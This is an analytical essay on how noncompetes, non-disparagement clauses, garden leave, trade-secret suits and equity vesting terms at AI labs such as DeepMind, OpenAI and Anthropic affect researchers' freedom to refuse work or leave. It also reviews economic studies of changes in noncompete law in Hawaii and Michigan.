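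A noncompete matters only to someone who wants to work for a competitor. A DeepMind researcher with a noncompete who thinks the lab is careless and wants to join a more careful one has to wait until it expires. A researcher who objects to what every large lab does and plans to move to a university or a government institute can usually start at once, unless her contract defines competition very broadly. Noncompetes therefore make leaving harder mainly for the researchers who otherwise have the best alternatives.

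### Would an English court enforce them?

English courts enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate business interests (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). Confidential technical knowledge is such an interest. In *Dyson v Pellerey* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld an order holding an engineer to a 12-month noncompete when he left Dyson for Tesla. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court removed two words that made a recruitment consultant's six-month noncompete too broad and upheld the rest. An English court could therefore enforce a DeepMind researcher's noncompete.

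The justification for making her wait is that she knows things a rival could use. If AI moves so fast that this knowledge loses much of its value within a year, Google should find a year's wait harder to defend than six months. But she would have to make this argument in court, against a company that can afford to lose, while her new employer waits to see whether she can start. According to Wiggin's *Non-Compete Clauses*, the British government's working paper on noncompetes noted that workers may obey even unenforceable clauses because they fear legal action.

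Since *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), an employer that breaches an employee's contract by dismissing her has generally lost the right to enforce her noncompete. If DeepMind dismissed a researcher without notice for refusing a task, and a court found that the refusal did not justify this, she could join a rival immediately. DeepMind can avoid this by giving her the notice her contract requires. The dismissal might still be unfair under the Employment Rights Act, but an unfair dismissal is not necessarily a breach of contract, and the noncompete would remain in force.

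### DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

A confidentiality clause forbids employees to reveal secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company, even if they rely only on public information. DeepMind's British contracts have contained a non-disparagement clause that lasts for life.

The clause became public through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then openly criticized the company despite her contract. She told Breese (2026, *‘Nice face of the devil’*) that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

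Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a November 3 Washington Post report in which one employee said that if the clause was not enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The protesters mainly worried that the clause would stop researchers from warning the public about AI risks.

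Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against people who have left, and an executive told British staff the same. A spokesperson said the company had recently removed the post-employment ban from new hires' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Existing contracts did not change, and employees asked Google to amend those too. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by December 1 Google was looking to do so. Her newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed the report.

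The staff have good reason to want the amendment. A statement that Google does not enforce a clause leaves the clause in place, and new managers could decide to enforce it. A former employee who had relied on the statement could cite it in her defense, but by then she would already be facing the lawsuit she had feared.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any agreement so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a warning to her employer or a suitable regulator that a model is likely to endanger people. A disclosure to a newspaper is normally protected only if she reasonably believed the information was substantially true, was not acting for personal gain, and acted reasonably in going to the press. Usually she must also have raised the matter before or had reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A worker who says only that Google's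 military work is immoral has not disclosed any of the kinds of wrongdoing listed in the Act, so a gag clause would still apply to her.

A gag clause mainly changes the employer's incentives. A lab that dismisses a well-known researcher risks, among other things, that she will explain why in public. If a gag clause prevents this, the lab risks less by dismissing her and has less reason to accommodate her. The clause does not stop anyone from refusing work, and it does not burden a researcher who means to leave quietly. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading lab with such a restrictive clause, although until 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign one or lose their vested shares.

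Some DeepMind staff want a contractual right to refuse certain work. About 1,200 employees in London are due to vote on whether a union should represent them. Its organizers want a collective agreement that lets members decline certain projects on ethical grounds, above all technology that lets armed forces automate killing. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind maintains that the union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which projects people work on. The law partly supports this position, because an employer forced to recognize a union has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. If the organizers won such a term, a researcher could refuse work it covered without proving that the work was illegal or dangerous.

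### The United States: void in California, enforceable in many other states

A Google researcher in Mountain View, California, can leave for Anthropic almost immediately, while a colleague in London may have to wait a year. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. Since 2024, California has also prohibited employers from trying to enforce a void noncompete, regardless of where and when the employee signed it, and has allowed employees to sue employers that do.

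The main exception covers people who sell a business. A researcher who founds a start-up and sells her shares to a large lab can make an enforceable promise not to compete with it. Several labs have acquired small companies largely to hire their researchers, so this exception may apply to some of the most senior people in the field.

Moving to California does not always release an employee from a noncompete. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), an executive left a Massachusetts betting company for a rival's Los Angeles office and argued that California law freed him from his one-year noncompete. The federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. Similarly, if a researcher left DeepMind in London for a job in San Francisco, DeepMind could sue in England under a contract governed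 by English law.

The United States has no federal ban on noncompetes like California's, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to impose one. In April 2024 it adopted a rule that would have banned almost all new noncompetes and voided most existing ones, except those of senior executives. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, holding that the agency had no power to make it. The FTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal in September 2025. It still pursues individual employers, and it opened the public inquiry into noncompetes that Mondaq mentions.

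Noncompete law is left to the states, which are moving in different directions. North Dakota and Oklahoma have long refused to enforce most noncompetes, and Minnesota banned new ones in 2023. Hawaii's 2015 ban covered only technology companies, and workers there changed jobs more often afterward. The most important recent change for AI is in Washington, home of Microsoft and Amazon. A law signed in March 2026 voids noncompetes there from June 30, 2027, including those already signed. Until then, Washington bans them only for people who earn less than about $127,000 a year, which few AI researchers do.

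Since July 2025, Florida has let employers hold well-paid staff to noncompetes or paid garden leave for up to four years. New York, where several labs have offices, has no general ban on noncompetes. Its governor vetoed one in 2023, and courts there enforce noncompetes they find reasonable.

Massachusetts generally limits noncompetes to 12 months and requires the employer either to pay at least half the employee's salary during that time or to provide something else the two agreed on. An employer cannot enforce a noncompete against someone it dismissed without cause. If a lab dismisses a researcher for refusing a task, whether it can enforce her noncompete therefore depends on whether the refusal counts as "cause", which the statute does not define. This exception does not protect a researcher who resigns in protest.

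### Britain's promised law

The British government has said it will change the law that allows DeepMind's noncompetes, but not how. On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation so that noncompetes no longer prevent promising start-ups and growing companies from hiring the people they want. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, quotes the official transcript and notes that the speech gave neither the law's scope nor a timetable. The promise followed a campaign by prominent figures in British technology against noncompetes and long notice periods, according to Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026). Founders had an interest in the change because a young company can seldom wait a year for an engineer.

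The wording does not make clear who would benefit. A law written for start-ups might free a researcher to leave DeepMind and found or join a small company, but not to move to the London office of OpenAI or Anthropic.

A government working paper from November 2025 estimated that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have noncompetes, typically lasting about six months. Its options included limiting their length, banning them completely, and banning them only for people paid below a certain salary. A complete ban would put DeepMind's researchers in nearly the same position as researchers in California. A three-month cap, which the previous government promised in 2023 but never enacted, would halve the common six-month wait and cut the longest by three quarters. A ban for low earners would not help AI researchers.

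Britain's competition authority, the CMA, argued for reform in its response to the paper and said labor mobility is important for growth. The finance industry is the main opponent. TheCityUK, its lobby group, accepts some reform but told the government not to undermine "Britain's world-class financial and related professional services companies", Ingham reported. Hedge funds and investment banks have also criticized the plan. They argue that a departing employee takes client relationships and strategy with her. David Palmer, a lawyer quoted by Ward-Brennan (2026) in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, said the courts already guard against unreasonable clauses. But the courts can do this only in cases that reach them, which does little for a researcher who obeys her clause because she cannot afford to challenge it.

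On the day of the speech, Crane (2026) wrote in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the government clearly intended to act but that it was not yet clear how. Few details have come out since. The Budget at the end of October gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. For now, the reasonableness test governs DeepMind's contracts.

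To enforce a noncompete in Germany, an employer must pay the former employee at least half of their last total pay for as long as it lasts, up to two years. Mondaq also lists France, Italy and Poland among the countries that require compensation. In the example of Researcher B, full pay during the noncompete made her indifferent between leaving and giving in. Half pay would reduce her exit cost by only $150,000, and she would still give in.

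### What employers can use instead

Employers have other ways to delay or deter a departure, and how many survive a ban depends on the place.

| | California now | Britain, if it banned noncompetes |
|---|---|---|
| Long notice with garden leave | Hard to enforce | Survives, unless the law also limits notice periods |
| Promise not to recruit former colleagues | Usually void | Probably survives |
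| Trade-secret suit | Survives | Survives |
| Inevitable disclosure | Courts reject it | Courts have not adopted it |

Suppose a contract requires six months' notice. When the researcher resigns, her employer can put her on garden leave, which means it takes away her access to its systems, sends her home and keeps paying her. She is still its employee, so she still owes it loyalty and cannot start work for a rival. An English court will not force her to work, but it can order her not to work for anyone else until the notice runs out, if the period is reasonable. The effect is almost the same as that of a paid noncompete, but a ban limited to restrictions after employment would not cover it. Ward-Brennan predicts that British firms will turn to garden leave for this reason, and *City leaders weigh employment policy alternatives to non-competes* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported that they were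 looking for alternatives as early as August. By her account, Burnham's pledge also covered lengthy notice periods, so this loophole may be closed before firms can use it. In California most employees are at will and can leave the same day, and a contract that used a notice period to keep them from joining a rival for months would invite a challenge under section 16600.

For a researcher who refuses unsafe work, garden leave is better than an unpaid noncompete because she has an income and her employer has to decide whether keeping her idle is worth a salary. But the employer can also use garden leave to silence her at the most important time. If she resigns over a model due for release in two months and her employer puts her on garden leave for six, she is still bound by an employee's duties when the model comes out.

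**Promises not to recruit colleagues.** Meyer, Fuller and Larter (2025), in *Government consultation on reforming non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, report the government's warning that employers who can no longer use noncompetes may rely more on other restrictions on former employees. One such restriction bars people who leave from hiring or approaching their former teammates. This hardly affects a researcher who refuses alone, but it matters more to a team that would like to refuse together and leave together if the company will not give way, because the first to leave cannot openly arrange jobs for the rest.

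Even where noncompetes are banned, a company can sue a departing employee for taking trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer in California who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models. Within days a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. While it lasted, the order had the effect of a noncompete, which California does not allow. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring a series of xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI told the former employees to take secrets or used any that they took.

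The two rulings suggest that someone who leaves with only her skills and memory has little to fear in California, though even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, while anyone who has copied files is at legal risk. That may include a researcher who keeps documents to prove that a model is unsafe. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her if she discloses trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect her if she gives them to a journalist, and she may have no violation to report, because much dangerous AI work is legal.

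Under the doctrine of **inevitable disclosure**, an employer can block an employee's move by arguing that the new job is so similar to the old one that she could not do it without drawing on what she knows. The employer does not have to show that she took anything. In the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker Oats for about five months because he knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year and the court doubted that he could avoid relying on them. This argument would be easy to make against an AI researcher, because if she knows which training methods failed at one lab, she will avoid them at the next, whatever her intentions.

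California's Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it creates an after-the-fact noncompete that the employee never agreed to. The federal trade-secrets act also forbids courts to block a job, or put conditions on it, merely because of what a person knows. In England, the Court of Appeal refused a comparable order in *Caterpillar Logistics v Huesca de Crean* (2012), where the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. Some other American states still allow the doctrine, and employers can try to use it in a state that bans noncompetes without also ruling it out.

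## Equity terms and what they do to leaving

Because of lost equity, a researcher in San Francisco, where noncompetes are void, can still lose more by leaving than a colleague in London who has to wait out a year on full salary. In the invented example, lost shares made up $1.0 million of Researcher B's $1.3 million exit cost. They would make up almost all of the exit cost for someone who could start another job immediately.

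### From grant to vested shares

Labs usually pay researchers a salary plus a *grant*, a promise of shares that become theirs if they stay. Some grants are stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a price fixed on the grant date, so they pay off only if the share price rises. Others are restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share at no charge once it vests.

A common vesting schedule runs four years with a one-year cliff. A researcher who leaves before her first anniversary gets none of the grant. A quarter vests on that anniversary, and the rest follows in equal monthly or quarterly instalments. When she leaves, she normally keeps her vested shares. Unvested shares go back to the company, usually whether she resigned or was dismissed. California's supreme court accepted this kind of arrangement in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). A stockbroker who had taken part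 of his pay in restricted stock resigned before it vested, and the court held that he had not stayed long enough to earn it.

Suppose a researcher receives a grant worth $2.4 million that vests monthly over four years, with a one-year cliff, and the share price never changes. Each month of work is then worth $50,000 in shares.

| She leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits | Would keep with no cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
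| 10 months | nothing | $2.4M | $0.5M |
| 12 months | $0.6M | $1.8M | $0.6M |
| 36 months | $1.8M | $0.6M | $1.8M |

Refusing is most expensive in the months just before the cliff. If her manager says "do it or go" in month ten, complying for two more months brings her $600,000 in shares, compared with $100,000 if the ultimatum comes in month 13. A researcher who can choose when to object therefore has a reason to keep quiet until her anniversary, and the work she objects to may be finished by then.

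The forfeited amounts overstate her loss, though, because unvested shares are pay for work she has not done yet. After three years, she would have to work another year to collect the last $600,000, and her next employer will also pay her for that year. If a rival offers the same $50,000 a month in shares, she loses no equity pay by leaving.

Growth in the share price does the most to keep her from leaving. If the price has risen fivefold since her grant, she now vests $250,000 a month, while a rival that thinks she is worth $50,000 a month in shares has no reason to pay five times as much. If she left after three years, she would forfeit $3.0 million and get $0.6 million from the rival over the same 12 months, a net loss of $2.4 million. Early employees of the most successful labs therefore have the most to lose by leaving. Many technology companies also give staff new grants every year,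 so someone who has stayed for three years may have as much unvested equity as she did on her first day.

Outside California, some companies also take back shares, even vested ones, from people who join a competitor. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024), Delaware's supreme court held that courts there should generally enforce such terms without the reasonableness review they apply to noncompetes. An employer can therefore use equity to discourage people from joining a competitor even when a court might not enforce a noncompete against them.

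### Turning vested shares into money

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. They have no public market, and company rules usually forbid selling them to outsiders without permission. Staff have to wait for the company to list on a stock exchange or for a *tender offer*, in which the company or investors it has approved buy shares at a set price.

Topline's *On My Mind* reports that most tender offers limit each seller to 20% of their vested shares. McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* reports that the company's 2025 buyback had the same limit, along with a ceiling of $2 million per person. It was open to current and former employees with at least two years' service. Someone with $5 million in vested shares could therefore raise at most $1 million before tax, and a colleague who had joined 18 months earlier would not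 have been eligible.

Options can be even harder to keep after leaving. A researcher who leaves often has only about 90 days to exercise vested options before they lapse, though some companies allow much longer. If she holds 100,000 options with an exercise price of $10, exercising them costs $1 million, and she may also owe tax on a gain that exists only on paper. At a private company she can't sell some of the shares to cover the bill, so she may lose vested options because she can't afford to exercise them.

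When a company goes public, a *lock-up* agreement stops insiders from selling shares, commonly for about six months. Unlike vesting, a lock-up usually applies equally to people who have left, so it gives nobody a reason to stay. But it delays the money that could support a researcher after she leaves, and the share price can fall in the meantime.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

At most companies a leaver risks only her unvested shares. At OpenAI, until May 2024, she risked everything she had not yet sold.

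OpenAI then paid its staff partly in *profit participation units*, which gave them a claim on future profits. They could sell these units only in company-run tender offers. The paperwork they signed on joining gave departing staff 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, but OpenAI's also barred departing staff from ever criticizing the company or revealing that they had agreed not to.

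*OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews documents that the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained and published in Vox. OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign rather than the 60 in their original contracts, though it extended the deadline when people pushed back. In one case, its lawyer discouraged a former employee from consulting an attorney. When employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from future tender offers instead, which would have left them with units they could not sell. It also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at zero.

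According to Mowshowitz, everyone signed the agreements until Daniel Kokotajlo declined. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that they bound more than 500 former employees.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a contract promising silence, which put at risk vested equity that AIWI values at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. He was refusing a contract rather than a task, and he had already given up his job, but the same reasoning applies. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss was $1 million, so promising silence must have been worse for him than losing that much. Most of his former colleagues apparently judged otherwise, or did not think they had much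 to say.

Vox published Piper's first article on the agreements in May 2024, and OpenAI reversed itself within about a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He added that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Business Insider reported that Piper then published incorporation papers from April 2023 that contained the provision and bore Altman's signature. OpenAI's chief strategy officer had told staff, in a message quoted by Hasnain, that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

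In a memo to former employees, OpenAI said it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to OpenAI, because the memo covered people who had refused to sign. Some early reports said he had given it up, which he had been prepared to do. Keeping it does not make his decision to refuse any less costly, because he expected to lose it at the time.

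Secrecy had made OpenAI's threat believable. While nobody could talk about the agreements, the company could have cancelled one person's units with little harm to itself. Once the public knew, doing so would have damaged its reputation with everyone it hoped to hire. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore helped hundreds of people who had already given in, as well as people who leave later, who no longer have to choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticize the company.

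The promise had gaps. Mowshowitz doubted that the memo was legally binding, and pointed out that OpenAI still controlled who could sell in its tender offers. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company would let former staff sell in the same rounds as current staff and up to the same limits. OpenAI could change that policy. Bullock and Arnold note that the law did not change, so another lab could still put similar terms in its contracts. Someone who leaves a company that controls the only market for her shares has good reason to sell as soon as she can and to be careful what she says until then.

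### Current terms at the labs

OpenAI has since greatly reduced the equity that new hires lose by leaving early. It cut their vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI wanted recent hires to be bolder, without worrying about being dismissed before any of their shares had vested, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025).

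The company presumably wanted to encourage bold research, but the same fear also discourages refusals. A researcher dismissed after ten months at OpenAI would now keep $500,000 of the $2.4 million grant in the table, rather than nothing. After the first year, the change makes no difference. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought the change was unlikely to spread to startups in general and attributed it to AI labs competing for the same few engineers.

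OpenAI is a private company, so its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Two months earlier, the company had promised special bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers, which The Verge reported it would pay in quarterly instalments over two years. An unpaid instalment gives someone the same reason not to refuse work as unvested stock does.

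Google and Meta are public companies, and their researchers can sell stock soon after it vests, except when company rules restrict trading. Neither company's standard grants have had a one-year cliff in recent years. A DeepMind researcher whose stock has vested can therefore sell it without Google's help, even if her noncompete prevents her from working for a rival. Senior hires negotiate their own terms, which can give them more to lose by leaving. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, more than $200 million over several years, most of which depended on his staying and on Meta's performance.

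**Bonuses that leavers must repay.** Some employers pay a signing bonus and demand it back if the employee leaves early. This can be worse for her than losing unvested stock, because she may have already spent the bonus or paid tax on it. California's AB 692 restricts these terms in contracts signed since January 1, 2026. An employer can still reclaim part of a signing bonus, but the amount must fall in proportion to the time worked, the repayment period cannot exceed two years, and the employee must have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of that period instead. The employer can reclaim the money only if she chose to leave or was dismissed for misconduct. A researcher who resigns in protest would therefore owe the money, but a lab that dismisses a researcher for refusing a task would have to argue that the refusal was misconduct.

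Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, while the shares went on sale at $83. The average option was worth about $80. This gain is like the fivefold growth in the earlier example, but on a far larger scale. No rival could easily match it, since anyone who joins another lab today receives equity at today's prices.

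Outstanding options and stock units covered shares worth $232.5 billion at the offering price, or $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). This average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher has, because it includes unvested awards and early employees hold far more than recent ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. Under an ordinary one-year vesting cliff, at least half the staff would have had nothing vested on the day of the listing. Some people leave before their shares vest anyway, as Jacob Coxon did.

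Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable. Directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares that day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. The lock-up then ends in stages for insiders and outside investors. About 300 million shares are released on December 15, a similar number on January 5, and about 350 million on each of two later dates up to February 2. Another 1.7 billion follow after the annual results, and smaller releases continue over the next year.

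Waiting is also risky. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, so someone with 100,000 locked-up shares lost almost $900,000 on paper in one day.

Anthropic also planned to issue Class E shares to its employees, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares would have no monetary value but would let staff other than the founders vote on limited matters. They would give employees a little of what Hirschman called voice without adding to the cost of leaving.

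### Do people stay for unvested shares?

The best evidence comes from companies outside AI. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018), Jochem, Ladika and Sautner used a US accounting change as a natural experiment. From mid-2005, companies had to record the cost of employee stock options as an expense while the options vested. Many avoided the charge by letting executives' unvested options vest early, which also removed a reason to stay. Voluntary departures of chief executives at these companies then roughly tripled.

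Companies chose whether to speed up vesting, so those that did might have differed from the others in ways that affected departures. But the new rule gave them a reason to do it that was unrelated to whether an executive wanted to leave, which makes it more plausible that the early vesting itself caused the departures. It is less clear whether the result applies to researchers. A chief executive near the end of a career can retire, while a 30-year-old researcher usually wants another job in the field. But researchers at the leading labs probably get better outside offers than most executives do, so removing their unvested equity might free even more of them to leave.

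In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep studied turnover among ordinary employees at American companies that had made large option grants to much of their workforce. Turnover fell in the years after a grant. To test whether the options were the cause, they looked at unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, which should affect people's willingness to leave even if nothing else about the job has changed. The results were consistent with a causal effect. But in the third year after the grant, turnover rose by as much as it had fallen in total before then, so the options had mostly delayed departures rather than prevented them.

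If AI researchers behave the same way, unvested equity may keep an unhappy researcher in her job for a year or two without changing her mind about leaving. That delay matters a great deal when the dispute is about a model due for release next month. She will tend to leave soon after a vesting date, regardless of when the dangerous work takes place. The effect could also last longer at AI labs than at the companies in the study, because new annual grants and steep growth in share prices keep adding to what she would forfeit.

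Anthropic's listing may provide a more direct test. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the first day of trading, but most shares are still locked up, so it is too early to tell.

Both studies measured departures but not refusals or objections. Early vesting reduced how much equity executives would lose by leaving, which should also have made it safer for them to object. But some of those who left might otherwise have stayed and argued.

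### When equity pays for a refusal

Equity also makes people rich enough to afford losing their jobs. Suppose a researcher's only wealth is her $2.4 million grant, and no other employer replaces what she forfeits. She loses 75% of the grant if she leaves after one year and 25% if she leaves after three, whatever happens to the share price.

Whether a rising share price keeps her from refusing therefore depends on how she thinks about money. If she would give up at most $1.0 million to avoid the work, she can refuse after three years at the original price, when she would forfeit $0.6 million, but not after a fivefold rise, when she would forfeit $3.0 million. If she would give up to a third of everything she has, she can refuse after three years at any price. The second attitude seems more realistic for someone whose shares have made her a multimillionaire, since she would still have $9.0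 million after forfeiting $3.0 million. In the refusal model, this means her moral cost, *m*, tends to grow as she gets richer.

Early employees of a successful lab may therefore have the most to lose by leaving, but also be the most free to leave. A recent hire lacks their wealth, has little reputation, and may have moved across the world for the job. She is probably in the weakest position, unless she joined a lab with no vesting cliff and has savings from an earlier job.

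Wealth helps a researcher refuse unsafe work only once it is out of the company's shares. A researcher with 100,000 Anthropic shares at $88.30 loses about $88,000 whenever the price falls by 1%, so she bears part of the financial loss if her refusal delays an important release. Options may also make staff less willing to expose wrongdoing, as Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found at companies that misreported their accounts. A researcher who sells her shares and invests the money elsewhere has an income to fall back on and a smaller personal stake in the release. Regular tender offers that include former staff therefore make a researcher more independent than a larger grant that she cannot sell.

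Rivals can also compensate a researcher for the unvested equity she gives up by leaving, and many are willing to because the labs compete for staff. The new grant usually has its own vesting schedule, so she again has a financial reason to stay. If it has a one-year cliff, she would lose the whole grant by leaving or being fired in her first year, just as she is finding out how her new employer treats safety. She can ask for immediate vesting or cash instead, and people in great demand sometimes get it.

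Universities, nonprofits and government institutes don't compensate researchers for the equity they give up by leaving a company, so whether a researcher can afford to move to one depends mainly on how much equity she has already sold.

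## Studies of changes in noncompete law

Economists have estimated how strongly noncompetes hold workers back by studying places that began or stopped enforcing them.

Comparing workers who have noncompetes with workers who don't would be misleading, because employers choose whom to ask. A company may want noncompetes mainly from the people its rivals are trying to hire, who would get more offers than their colleagues in any case. Comparing states has a similar problem. Engineers in California change jobs often, but that could be because so many technology companies are close together.

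A change in the law avoids much of this because the workers it affects did not choose it. Researchers track those workers before and after the change and compare them with similar workers in places where the law stayed the same. If quarterly departures rise from 9 to 11 per 100 workers in the state that changes its law, and from 9 to 10 elsewhere, researchers attribute one extra quarterly departure per 100 workers to the law. Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the change.

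Most of these studies use payroll records or patents, so they measure pay and job changes. None of the studies recorded whether anyone refused a task or reported a danger. Balan (2021) notes that conventional economic research also fails to measure whether noncompetes make it harder to escape an abusive employer. The studies can test whether removing a noncompete makes it easier to leave a job, but not whether people who can leave more easily refuse tasks more often.

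### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Among the legal changes that economists have studied, Hawaii's ban covers the workers most similar to AI staff. Starting in July 2015, the state prohibited noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses, those that earn most of their income from software or information technology.

*Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers with workers in the state's other industries and with technology workers in other states. A third comparison combined the two by taking the change in the gap between technology workers and other workers in Hawaii and subtracting the change in the same gap in other states. This removes the effect of anything that happened to Hawaii's whole economy or to the whole technology industry.

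In the combined comparison, departures rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4.2%. About 9.1% of Hawaii's technology workers had left their employer each quarter before the ban, so the increase amounts to roughly one more departure per quarter for every 100 workers. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%. The effects were larger in the first year than in the nine months after it:

| Effect of the ban | First year | Next nine months |
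|---|---|---|
| New hires' pay | +5.5% | +1.7% |
| All workers' pay | +1.0% | +0.1% |
| Departures per 100 workers each quarter | +1.1 | +0.7 |

New hires probably gained more because the ban covered only new contracts and because employers seldom renegotiate existing pay. The timing of the departures is harder to explain, because they rose most in the first year, when most technology workers in Hawaii still had older contracts that the ban did not cover. Some workers may have wrongly thought that the ban voided their noncompetes, and some employers may have stopped enforcing old clauses.

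This evidence comes from one small state, Hawaii, and the size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Departures rose 12.5% relative to technology workers in other states, but only 3% relative to all other industries in Hawaii, because part of the first-year surge reversed. The law also banned clauses that stop departing workers from recruiting former colleagues, so the noncompete ban may not account for the whole effect.

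Balasubramanian and colleagues tracked workers' careers using records from 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who had started in a state that did not enforce noncompetes. This evidence is weaker than the Hawaiian result because it comes from comparing states rather than from following a change in the law.

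Hawaii's technology workers earned roughly $6,500 a month before the state banned their noncompetes, far less than leading AI labs pay. An AI lab loses more when a researcher joins a rival, so it has more reason to enforce a noncompete, which suggests that a ban would matter more in AI than it did in Hawaii. But it could also matter less, because a rival lab can wait for someone it badly wants, and Google typically pays its London researchers during their noncompetes.

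The payroll records also don't distinguish dismissals from resignations. A researcher dismissed for refusing a task and one who resigned in protest would both count as departures, and the records would not show a refusal by a researcher who kept her job. Economists could fill this gap by surveying engineers at Microsoft and Amazon, before and after Washington State's coming ban takes effect, about whether they had objected to any work.

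### Michigan's accidental reversal

Michigan's law changed in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake. A 1905 statute had voided noncompetes there, but in March 1985 the state repealed it as part of a general antitrust reform, with no mention of noncompetes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. Lawyers soon noticed, and in 1987 the legislature confirmed that employers could enforce reasonable noncompetes. A Michigan lawyer later told Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, "We backed our way into it" (*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, 2008). The change makes a good natural experiment because neither employers nor workers could have prepared for it.

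Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who had filed patents before the change, in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. This misses some moves, but it should miss them in every state. In the late 1980s, mobility levelled off in Michigan while it kept rising in the other states.

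The size of the effect is uncertain. The 2008 draft estimates that Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, report a drop of 8.1%, and Balasubramanian and colleagues quote 15.4% from the published 2009 article.

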